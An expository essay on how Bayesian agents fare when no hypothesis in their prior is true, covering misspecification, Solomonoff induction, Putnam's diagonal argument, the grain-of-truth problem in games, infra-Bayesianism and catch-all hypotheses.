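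The agent spends a smaller and smaller share of its time near fifty-fifty, even though the evidence favours neither hypothesis in the long run. This happens because the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to grow, and is typically around 8 after 100 tosses and around 80 after 10,000. The chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses is about 48% after 100 tosses and about 94% after 10,000. Late in the sequence, the agent will almost certainly be confident in one of them, and which one is a matter of chance.

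Exact ties are rare, and *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point even though the model is wrong. Near ties matter more in practice. If one hypothesis is only very slightly closer to the truth than another, the odds will eventually drift towards it, but random fluctuations can outweigh this drift for a very long time.

### A guarantee that needs no truth

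The bound on the agent's total loss in the favourable case never used the assumption that T was true. Let h be any hypothesis on the agent's list and E the whole run of data so far. The marginal probability P(E) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is P(h) × P(E | h), so

P(E) ≥ P(h) × P(E | h).

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−ln P(E) ≤ −ln P(E | h) + ln(1/P(h)).

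The left side is the agent's total log loss, because the product of its successive forecasts is its probability for the whole run. The first term on the right is the total log loss of h. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most ln(1/P(h)). This holds for every hypothesis with a positive prior and every sequence of observations, whatever process produced them.

The total penalty is fixed, so the average penalty per observation goes to zero as observations accumulate. The penalty also grows slowly as the list gets longer. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, mentions a prior for an infinite list in which hypothesis number k has probability 1/(k(k + 1)). Under that prior, the thousandth hypothesis has a probability of about one in a million, and the penalty relative to it is 13.8 nats.

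In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the agent's trust in each. On this reading, none of the experts has to be right, as long as the agent shifts its trust quickly enough towards whichever is doing best.

But the best expert may still predict poorly. In the example with biases 0.4 and 0.7, the hypothesis 0.4 has a log loss of 71.4 nats on a run of 50 heads and 50 tails. The agent's loss is 72.0 nats, and the difference is within the ln 2 bound. A forecaster that always gave heads a probability of one half would have had a loss of only 69.3 nats. The agent falls behind that forecaster by about another 2 nats with every further hundred tosses.

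The guarantee doesn't ensure good decisions either. Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that pays $1 on tails and costs $1.40 on heads. An agent that is sure of a bias of 0.4 expects to gain 4 cents per toss, so it accepts. It actually loses an average of 20 cents per toss, but keeps accepting because the results only strengthen its belief in 0.4. Demski and Garrabrant note a similar gap for AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers all computable environments. The bound on its prediction loss holds even if the true environment is not among its hypotheses, but the existing proofs that it acts well assume that it is. They add that without this assumption, an agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily far off, and it may misidentify causes.

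Whether misspecification harms an agent depends on what the agent uses its predictions for. In an example from Leike, a coin lands heads a third of the time, but a forecaster is certain that it lands heads a quarter of the time. If the forecaster only has to guess each toss, its false belief does no harm, because it always guesses tails, as it would if it knew the truth.

### Linear regression with the wrong noise

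Many applications use squared error, the square of the difference between a predicted value and the actual one, to judge predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested how Bayesian updating performs by this measure in linear regression, a widely used statistical model that treats a quantity Y as a weighted sum of other quantities, called covariates, plus random noise. The agent in their main experiments did not know how many covariates mattered. Its models ranged from no covariates to 50, or 100 in a second version, and its prior favoured the simpler ones.

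Only the first four covariates actually mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. Grünwald and van Ommen generated data in two ways. In the correct-model experiments, the noise had a variance of 1/40 at every data point, consistent with the agent's assumption that the variance is constant. In the wrong-model experiments, they tossed a fair coin for each point. If it landed tails, the point had random covariates as before and noise with a variance of 1/20. If it landed heads, the covariates and Y were all zero. The average noise variance was again 1/40.

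The zero points look harmless because they lie exactly where the true weights predict. The agent's only false assumption was that the noise was uniform. Its support included a hypothesis with the correct four weights, which had the smallest divergence from the truth and the lowest squared error of any hypothesis in the support.

Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian updating did very well when the model was correct, with a maximum of either 50 or 100 covariates. When the model was wrong, it did badly on every measure. It favoured models with many irrelevant covariates, had a high squared error, and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 covariates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited number it would probably never recover, though they do not prove this for linear regression. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier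 proved that such a failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

This is consistent with the theorems about the nearest hypothesis, which require stronger conditions than the ones that suffice when the model is correct. It is also consistent with the guarantee about log loss, because the agent predicts with an average over many hypotheses, and that average can have a shape that none of them has. For example, if many lines pass close to the origin and fan out on either side, averaging their predictions gives a narrow spread near the origin and a wide one elsewhere. This resembles data with no noise at the zero points and a lot of noise at the others. The average can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though most of the lines in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression" and trace the high squared error to it. By their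 account, standard Bayesian updating is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. When η is 1, this is ordinary updating, and when η is 0, the agent ignores the data. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. In a simpler experiment, where the agent fitted polynomials to 100 points, it chose about 0.4. SafeBayes did nearly as well as standard updating when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given error in the wrong-model experiments as in the correct-model ones, as one would expect when half the points carry little information.

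The remedy cannot give any probability to a missing hypothesis, because a prior of zero times any power of the likelihood is still zero. In the *Supplementary material* to the published version, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that the remedy cannot handle every problem of misspecification. They also describe their wrong-model experiment as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often anything similar happens with real data. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a model with one small error will give only slightly wrong answers.

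### Predictors that no mixture can match

The guarantee about log loss requires each hypothesis to have a positive prior probability, which is impossible for all members of an uncountable set. Ryabko constructed an uncountable set of predictors for which a single predictor can match the best member on any data, in the sense that its average excess loss per observation goes to zero. But he proved that whatever prior a Bayesian agent puts on the set, there are data on which its total excess loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of observations.

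The construction starts from sequences of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s settles at one third. For each such sequence, Ryabko defines a predictor. As long as the data match the sequence, this predictor assigns probability 1/3 to 1 and 2/3 to 0, as one would for a coin with bias 1/3. Once the data depart from the sequence, it predicts the symbol 2 from then on. On its own sequence, each predictor has a log loss of about 0.918 bits per symbol (using base-2 logarithms). Someone who always predicts with the 1/3 coin has the same loss on all of these sequences, without knowing which one is coming.

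When an agent averages over the devoted predictors, only those whose sequences begin with the n symbols observed so far still count. The agent's probability for the data is therefore the probability under the 1/3 coin multiplied by the prior share of these remaining predictors. There are roughly 2^(0.918n) typical ways for such a sequence to begin, so that share is usually no more than about 2^(−0.918n). This adds another 0.918 bits per symbol to the 0.918 bits of loss from the coin, for a total of about 1.84. Giving equal probability to all three symbols every time would result in a loss of only 1.58 bits per symbol.

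The example is contrived, and the failure comes more from the set of hypotheses than from Bayes' theorem. An agent that added the plain 1/3 coin to its list, with any positive prior, would match the best devoted predictor on all of these sequences. Ryabko says that the result isn't about Bayesian versus non-Bayesian methods, since other standard ways of combining predictors appear to fail on the same set. The example shows that the best way to combine a set of false hypotheses may be to use a hypothesis that is neither in the set nor an average of its members.

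This cannot happen if the truth belongs to the set. Ryabko's 2020 book shows that, for any predictor, some Bayesian average over countably many members of the set has an expected total loss that is higher by at most about 8 log n after n observations, whichever member is true. An average also suffices, at least in the long run, if the truth lies outside the set but some member's prediction error still goes to zero. Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a set large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if no predictor can then do well on every member.

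## Can a prior be made wide enough to leave nothing out?

An agent that wants to follow Ryabko's advice but has no idea what process generates its data might try to include every hypothesis. It can't give positive probability to uncountably many, but it could try to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam found a different obstacle.

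### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to define how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates his argument in terms of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a rule that takes the symbols so far and gives a probability that the next one is 1. It is computable if some program can calculate that probability, given unlimited time and memory. Putnam required that a universal method of prediction eventually learn any pattern a program can generate, and that it be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no method meets both requirements.

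For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. The first symbol is 0 if the predictor, run before any symbols have appeared, assigns 1 a probability above 1/2, and is 1 otherwise. The same rule determines each later symbol, with the predictor run on the sequence so far. The predictor therefore assigns each symbol a probability of at most 1/2 before it appears. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor and comparing its probabilities with 1/2.

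Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n symbols, is a simple case. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third is 1, and then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is 0. The sequence keeps alternating in this way, which is the same pattern that an agent cannot learn if its hypotheses all describe coins with a fixed bias.

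If we add the missing pattern to the agent's hypotheses, the agent misses a different sequence. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to strict alternation starting with 1, and 1/2 to the hypotheses behind Laplace's rule. Its probability that the first symbol is 1 is now 3/4, so the new sequence starts with 0. This refutes the alternation hypothesis and leaves the agent with Laplace's rule, and the construction continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The agent now misses a sequence that starts with 0, 1 and then alternates. Any further repair that a program can carry out produces another computable predictor, which also misses a sequence.

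Carnap thought some patterns weren't worth learning, such as Putnam's example of a law under which exactly the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, quotes Carnap's reply that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam answered that scientists could establish the prime-number law with their existing methods if it were true, so an adequate account of those methods has to allow for it. Putnam seems to be right, since a scientist who saw the pattern continue through the first thousand primes would surely accept it.

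Putnam also believed that his argument does not apply to a different method. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each moment the method accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually accepts it and never abandons it. As Sterkenburg points out, following earlier work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, this leaves open where the proposals come from. If a program generates them, the whole method is computable and Putnam's construction works against it too. If they come from outside the method, a Bayesian agent could receive them the same way. Putnam's argument therefore shows a limit on all computable methods of prediction, not just Bayesian ones.

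Computable Bayesian agents have drawbacks of their own, however. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, compares them with other computable learners that try to predict the next symbol of a computable sequence. If a computable learner can master a class of sequences, so can some computable Bayesian. But to match the most powerful learners, Bayesians may have to forgo high confidence in their predictions, however much data they collect. Their priors also can't always include all their background knowledge.

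### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that learns every computable pattern. It meets Putnam's first requirement but, as Solomonoff knew, fails the second.

In its simplest form, the predictor is a Bayesian average over all computable hypotheses. These include programs that print a definite sequence, such as the binary digits of π, and programs that calculate probabilities, such as those of a coin with bias 0.7. Number the hypotheses μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and give each a positive weight w(i), with weights that add up to at most 1. The probability of a finite sequence x is then

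ξ(x) = w(1) × μ₁(x) + w(2) × μ₂(x) + …

A popular choice of weight is 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hypothesis. A hypothesis with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior favours simple hypotheses. (The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1.)

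For each hypothesis i, ξ(x) is at least w(i) × μᵢ(x), which means that the mixture dominates all the computable hypotheses. If one of them is true, the agent has a grain of truth, so its predictions merge strongly with the truth. Even if none of them is true, the weights above ensure that its total log loss exceeds any computable predictor's by at most L bits. Laplace's rule is one of those predictors, so the mixture does nearly as well as it does on every sequence of coin tosses.

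Putnam's argument shows that no program can calculate the mixture's predictions. If one could, the sequence built to defeat the mixture would be computable. It would then be one of the hypotheses with positive weight, so the mixture would learn it, which contradicts how the sequence was built. The difficulty is in listing the hypotheses. Some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no program can list all those that always give one while leaving out the rest.

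The mathematician Leonid Levin found a way around this in the early 1970s by including the faulty programs. Programs in his class may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the two possible next symbols can add up to less than the probability of the sequence so far. A program can list this larger class and can approximate the mixture's probability for any finite sequence from below, using estimates that never decrease. The mixture even belongs to the class it averages over, which looks like what Putnam had ruled out.

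But Sterkenburg shows that the problem returns when the prior is used to predict. The probability of the next symbol is the probability of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. The estimates of both probabilities keep rising, so their ratio can rise or fall, and nobody can tell how close the current estimate of the ratio is to the true value.

Sterkenburg proves that no cleverer method of approximating the predictions from below exists. If one did, the predictor would have to learn the sequence of all 1s, which is computable. After enough 1s it would give another 1 a probability above 1/2, and the rising estimates of that probability would pass 1/2 after a finite time. We could then make the next symbol a 0, add 1s until the estimates again pass 1/2, add another 0, and continue. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives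 a probability below 1/2 to each of infinitely many 0s, so it never learns the sequence. This contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence. If we instead allow estimates that eventually converge but give no way to tell how close they are, and look for the best predictor of that kind, Putnam's original argument applies again, as it does at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

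Anyone who wants to use the mixture therefore has to cut the calculation short. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines this with a second difficulty, which is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and the theory doesn't single one out. Defenders of the mixture reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run, because priors based on different languages come to agree if the truth is computable. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the mixture, so defenders who recommend approximations can't use this reply.

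Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's mixture amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. That seems right about the mixture as a practical guide, but it is still useful as a theoretical limit because it shows how much a countable prior can cover when computational limits are ignored.

### What the mixture leaves out

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims that the computable hypotheses cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment", and bases this on the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis is that Turing's machines can compute anything a person could work out by following explicit rules, which doesn't imply that nature is limited to what those rules can compute. The statistician Mark Schervish wrote in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as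 statisticians". The mixture assumes that every physical process is computable, which may be true but would be a substantial discovery about the world.

The mixture leaves out every hypothesis that no program can compute. There are uncountably many of these, including coins whose bias has uncomputable digits. The agent still predicts such a coin well, thanks to Laplace's rule, but gives zero probability to its exact bias. The mixture also leaves out a device whose nth symbol is 1 if the nth computer program halts and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can generate this sequence, and the mixture gives the complete sequence probability zero.

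The mixture also excludes itself and the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it. The mixture gives each symbol of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss after n symbols is at least n bits. Its loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, so every computable predictor must also lose at least n bits minus a constant, which is not appreciably better than treating the sequence as a series of fair coin tosses.

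A more modest defence is that the mixture only has to do well whenever some possible method does. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way, by arguing that it succeeds if anything can. Sterkenburg finds this more promising than a claim about nature, because the methods people can follow are plausibly the computable ones. But the mixture isn't computable, so by that standard it isn't a possible method and can't be the best of them.

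### Wide support that does not lead to the truth

Statisticians often try to cover a wide range of possibilities without listing programs. They use a prior over all probability distributions of a given kind, rather than assuming that the data follow a simple curve with a few unknown numbers. Describing one such distribution may take infinitely many numbers, so the family is infinite-dimensional. The prior can have wide support, meaning that it puts positive probability on every neighbourhood of every member. Wide support was enough for the posterior to converge to the true bias of a coin, but in 1963 David Freedman showed that it is not enough in general.

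In his example, the observations are positive integers with no upper limit. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, but the posterior concentrates on a particular false distribution. A simpler version shows how this can happen.

Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, reports the number of tosses, and starts again. The true probability of the number k is 2^(−k). The agent gives probability 1/2 to the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads three quarters of the time. It divides the other half among hypotheses h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, where h_m is the hypothesis that the coin is fair but no report ever exceeds m. The probability of any event under h_m differs from its true probability by at most 2^(−m), so h_m is almost exactly right for large m. Every neighbourhood of the truth therefore contains some of these hypotheses and has positive probability.

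Now let the prior probabilities of these hypotheses shrink very fast, with that of h_m proportional to e^(−10^m). Eventually a report exceeds m, and the probability of h_m drops to zero. The hypotheses remaining at any time are those that allow for the largest number reported so far. Each report favours them over the biased coin by about 0.29 nats on average. The number m takes about 2^m reports to turn up, so by then they have gained about 0.29 × 2^m nats. But h_m started about 10^m nats behind because of its prior. For m = 10, the gain is about 300 nats and the initial deficit is ten billion. The gap widens as m grows, and the agent becomes certain that the coin is biased.

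Lorraine Schwartz found a condition in 1965 that rules this out for independent observations. For every ε > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is below ε. The example fails this condition because each h_m gives zero probability to reports that do occur, which makes its divergence infinite. Suppose we change h_m so that it divides the remaining probability of 2^(−m) among the numbers above m, in the proportions that the biased coin would give. Its divergence is then only 0.29 × 2^(−m). No report can eliminate it, and steady gains from the evidence eventually outweigh any fixed disadvantage in its prior weight. With the same prior weights, the agent now converges on the truth, although it may take an extremely long time.

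Schwartz's condition is weaker than the grain-of-truth condition, since no single hypothesis needs positive probability. But the agent must still give positive probability to the set of hypotheses that predict nearly as well as the truth, and wide support in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee this.

Freedman proved in 1965 that, for data like these, the combinations of truth and prior that lead to convergence form a topologically negligible set. This is less serious in practice because statisticians don't pick priors at random, and several standard families of priors work well for such data. But Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that a prior a statistician might well choose can also fail. In their example, an agent estimates a quantity from measurements whose errors have a symmetric distribution of otherwise unknown shape. For some shapes, the agent's estimate keeps swinging between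 two wrong values however many measurements it makes.

### Learning about other learners

So far, the process generating the data has not depended on what the agent does. In a game, the other players also learn and respond to the agent's actions, which makes it much harder to include the true process in the prior.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play a game whose rules they know, each choosing the best response to their beliefs about the others. They showed that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on that player's own prior and calculations. Each player therefore needs a set of hypotheses that includes the best responses of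 players who reason from sets of the same kind.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which each player's prior includes the strategy the other actually uses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", for various t. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect from then on. This strategy has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. If we add the strategy "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move" to the set, the best response is no longer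 in the set.

Matching pennies shows the conflict most clearly. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player uses a computable program to predict the second player's choice, and shows whichever side it assigns the higher probability. If the second player can run the same program, he wins every round by showing the other side, which is Putnam's construction. To foresee this, the first player would have to run the second player's program, which runs hers, and the calculation would never end.

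In 1997, John Nachbar proved a general theorem about this kind of conflict for a large class of repeated games. The theorem concerns the set of strategies that each player can learn to predict. If both players' sets are of a similar kind, and are varied enough to include simple variants of the strategies they already contain, then the players' best responses cannot all belong to the sets that their opponents can learn to predict. A player can avoid this with a peculiar enough set, as in the prisoner's dilemma example, but it is hard to see why a player who knew little about the opponent would start with one.

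Leike and colleagues avoid the conflict with a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary black box that solves problems a program could not solve alone. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether a given program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer.

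The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where the oracle may answer randomly.

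Leike and colleagues then take the set of all environments that a program can compute with this oracle. There are countably many, so each can have positive prior probability. They prove that the set also contains the Bayesian mixture over its members and the actions of an agent that chooses optimally according to that mixture. An environment may therefore contain other agents of the same kind, and each agent's prior still has a grain of truth. Putnam's construction no longer defeats the predictor either, because a program that uses the oracle to contradict the mixture is one of the mixture's own hypotheses. In the long run the mixture gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, and the program's output becomes random with the same probabilities, so the prediction is correct.

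No computer can run this agent exactly, either. Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one such oracle with estimates that eventually converge but, as with Solomonoff's mixture, nobody knows when the estimates are close.

They also show that a grain of truth doesn't ensure good decisions if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In their example, two such agents play matching pennies. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by showing the opposite of the pattern. It never tries because its prior gives a high probability to receiving no reward ever again if it departs from its routine, so it never collects the evidence that would refute this. Agents avoid this problem if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random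 from the posterior, acting for a while as if it were true, and then drawing again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

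The agent can then learn something about others that resemble it from what it is about to do. If two identical agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, and both do better than if they had defected. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents eventually reach a state where each acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, if each has a grain of truth. For a prior that covers all computable universes, they use reflective oracles to guarantee the grain of truth, so the result depends on the same imaginary device and on unlimited computation.

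### Agents smaller than their world

Demski and Garrabrant object to this whole approach because a real agent is part of its world and therefore smaller than it. Agents that use Solomonoff's mixture or an oracle can hold every possible world in memory, in full detail, and work out what each implies. A real agent can't store even one complete description of its world, because the description would have to include the agent. That part alone would be as large as the agent itself, leaving no room to describe anything else.

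Another difficulty, besides the prior's size, is that the agent's beliefs can change the facts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. Reflective oracles handle such cases by randomizing, but agents that use them still need unlimited processing power.

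A true hypothesis with positive prior probability is of no use to an agent that can't calculate its predictions. A small agent could have the true hypothesis in compressed form, such as the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, which might fit on a few pages. But to apply Bayes' theorem, the agent needs the likelihood of its next observation under that hypothesis, and it may be unable to work this out from those pages. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it then doesn't know how much credit the hypothesis should get when the observation arrives.

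Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is one response to this problem. It allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, suppose a device prints a 1 at every even position, while a process too complicated for the agent to model determines the odd positions. A standard hypothesis has to give probabilities for the odd positions too, and these may all be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even positions are certain to be 1, and this set contains the true distribution whatever happens at the odd positions.

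The agent picks the action whose worst expected result, across all the distributions in the set, is best. Suppose it may bet a dollar at even odds on any symbol. It bets on 1 at even positions, where it always wins, and doesn't bet at odd positions, because any bet there loses in the worst case. It therefore gains a dollar every two symbols without knowing anything about the odd positions. If it is unsure which set is right, it can start with a prior over several sets and learn from experience. In favourable cases, where no early mistake does permanent damage, it eventually does about as well as the best policy for the true set could guarantee.

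The agent no longer needs a complete description of the true process, but at least one set with positive prior probability must still contain that process. If the device occasionally prints a 0 at an even position, the set in the example is wrong, and the agent needs another set that allows exceptions. Larger sets are more likely to contain the true process, but they guarantee less. The set of all distributions always contains the true process, but an agent with only that hypothesis would never place a bet.

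## Why does adding "none of the above" not simply solve the problem?

An agent that can't list every hypothesis can add a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the listed ones is true, and reserve some probability for it. Statisticians argued over this idea in a discussion published in 1962.

Barnard (1962), in *The “catch-all” factor*, pointed out that probabilities add up to 1 only over a complete list of possibilities, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of an observation given "something else" would be particularly vague, but thought that the prior probability of "something else" was usually very small. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not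 know.

Lindley, who later gave Cromwell's rule its name, called this a red herring. In his view, a posterior only describes how belief divides among the hypotheses suggested so far, and if someone proposes a brilliant new one tomorrow, the agent adds it. Bartlett, another participant, objected that the new hypothesis would then have a prior of zero one day and a positive prior the next. Lindley answered that he kept a probability ε for other hypotheses. His stated probabilities were conditional on the remaining 1 − ε, and when Barnard pressed him, he replied that all probabilities are conditional.

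Savage's example of the melting point of the element californium shows the strength of this position. Asking for the melting point assumes that there is one, although californium might turn directly into gas or soften gradually like glass. A chemist can still use thermometer readings to calculate a posterior for the melting point, given that it exists. The calculation doesn't require the probability that there is no melting point, or the probability of the readings in that case. Much of science gives useful answers to conditional questions like this one.

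Barnard's case is strongest when someone has to compare conclusions or act on them. Suppose two experiments on different pennies each give a probability of 1/3 that the penny is unbiased, but the experimenters considered different alternatives. Barnard saw no reason to treat the two pennies alike, because the probabilities depend on different assumptions. Lindley said that a third means the same thing in both cases and he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that this makes sense only for someone who knows that the assumptions are true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which the parties cancel if the condition fails. Barnard accepted that people can make such bets but said this was not the aim. Likelihoods already give the odds of one hypothesis against another. Probability was supposed to add the odds of a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe", and for that the agent needs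 the number Barnard had asked for.

### The missing likelihood

The food inspector's case shows how much depends on that number. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and splits the other 0.99 equally between the clean kitchen and the careless one. Five dishes out of five then test positive. The two explicit hypotheses contribute

0.495 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.495 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10⁻⁴

to the marginal probability. If L is the likelihood of the catch-all, its posterior is

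0.01 × L / (0.01 × L + 1.58 × 10⁻⁴).

| Likelihood of the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all | Posterior of the careless kitchen | Marginal probability of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.0102 |
| 1/32 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.00047 |
| 0.00016 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00016 |
| One in a million | 0.00006 | 0.99994 | 0.00016 |

Each of these likelihoods corresponds to a way "something else" could be true. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain. If each dish had an even chance of testing positive, the likelihood would be 1/32. In a kitchen where about 6% of dishes test positive, it would be about one in a million. The catch-all covers these cases and many more, so its likelihood is an average over them, weighted by how probable each would be if neither explicit hypothesis were true. The inspector can't calculate this average because she hasn't thought of most of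 the cases.

The uncertainty spreads to the other hypotheses because every posterior is calculated by dividing by the marginal probability. If the inspector says only that the catch-all's likelihood is between 0 and 1, its posterior could be anything from 0 to 0.98. Her probability that the kitchen is careless could then be anything from 0.016 to almost 1, even though she knows exactly how probable five positives are in a careless kitchen. The vagueness Savage conceded is therefore serious even when the catch-all's prior is only one in a hundred.

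### Giving the catch-all a likelihood

The inspector could choose a likelihood, but she must do so before seeing the data. Schiffels (2017) uses an idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes to describe what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that 100 tosses of a coin give 55 heads. The probability of getting that number of heads with a fair coin is about 0.048. But one can always invent a "sure-thing hypothesis", under which exactly the observed sequence of heads and tails had to occur, so its likelihood is 1. Anyone who tests a fair coin against "all possible alternatives" has to deal with such hypotheses.

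No single hypothesis can give probability 1 to whatever happens. Five dishes have 32 possible outcomes, so there are 32 hypotheses that each make a different outcome certain. If the inspector has no reason to prefer any of them, she might give each an equal share of the catch-all's prior. The catch-all then gives every outcome a probability of 1/32, the same as tossing a fair coin for each dish.

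If the "none of the above" hypothesis treats all binary sequences as equally likely, it prevents learning, even though it looks like a neutral way to express ignorance. Half of the sequences with any given beginning continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so the hypothesis gives each possible next symbol a probability of 1/2, however much data the agent has seen.

Suppose an agent has two explicit hypotheses about a binary sequence. Under one, each symbol is independently a 1 with probability 0.2, and under the other, with probability 0.8. The agent gives the fair-coin catch-all a prior of 0.01 and splits the rest equally. The data alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Each pair of symbols has probability 0.16 under either explicit hypothesis and 0.25 under the catch-all, so the catch-all reaches a posterior of about 47% after 20 symbols and almost 99% after 40. The agent has correctly concluded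 that both explicit hypotheses are false, but it still predicts each symbol with probability 1/2 and does not learn the alternation.

The catch-all's posterior can also fall toward zero when the catch-all is true. If the data repeat the block 1110 forever, neither explicit hypothesis is true, but the 0.8 hypothesis gives each block a probability of about 0.102, and the fair coin gives it 0.0625. After 100 symbols, the posterior of the catch-all is below one in ten million. By then, it measures how well a fair coin predicts the data compared with two biased ones, rather than how probable it is that both explicit hypotheses are false.

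Another option is to give the catch-all the average likelihood of the explicit hypotheses. Romanovskiy's *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (2022) discusses this idea, which Strevens had raised and quickly dismissed. If the average uses the prior weights, the catch-all's posterior always equals its prior, as in the third row of the table, so no evidence can count for or against it. Romanovskiy's own objection is that a new theory may give the evidence a very different probability from its predecessors. For example, special relativity made it certain that light in a vacuum has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion, while the average probability under earlier theories was lower.

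A more flexible catch-all has an adjustable parameter. Suppose the inspector's catch-all is that dishes test positive at some fixed but unknown rate, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Five positives then have a likelihood of 1/6 under the catch-all, and its posterior probability is about 0.91. Her probability that a sixth dish will test positive is about 0.80, compared with 0.20 when she had only her two original hypotheses. This improves her predictions, but contaminated strips and a kitchen that infects every dish predict the same results in these tests. She would need a different kind of test to tell them apart, such as trying a strip on a clean plate.

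Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a parameter as indexing a family of probability functions, one for each value. Adding a parameter adds only the members of that family to the agent's support. A parameter for the rate of 1s doesn't help with 010101... A parameter for the chance that a symbol repeats the one before it does help, because the agent learns that this chance is close to zero. But if the data are 00110011..., half of the symbols repeat the one before, and the agent again predicts 1/2. Learning this pattern requires a hypothesis in which each symbol depends on the previous two, and that hypothesis fails on other patterns.

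Wenmackers and Romeijn instead define the catch-all as the set of all probability functions that no known theory produces. This set leaves nothing out, but it has no likelihood until someone assigns weights to its members. Those weights turn the catch-all into one more hypothesis that makes definite predictions.

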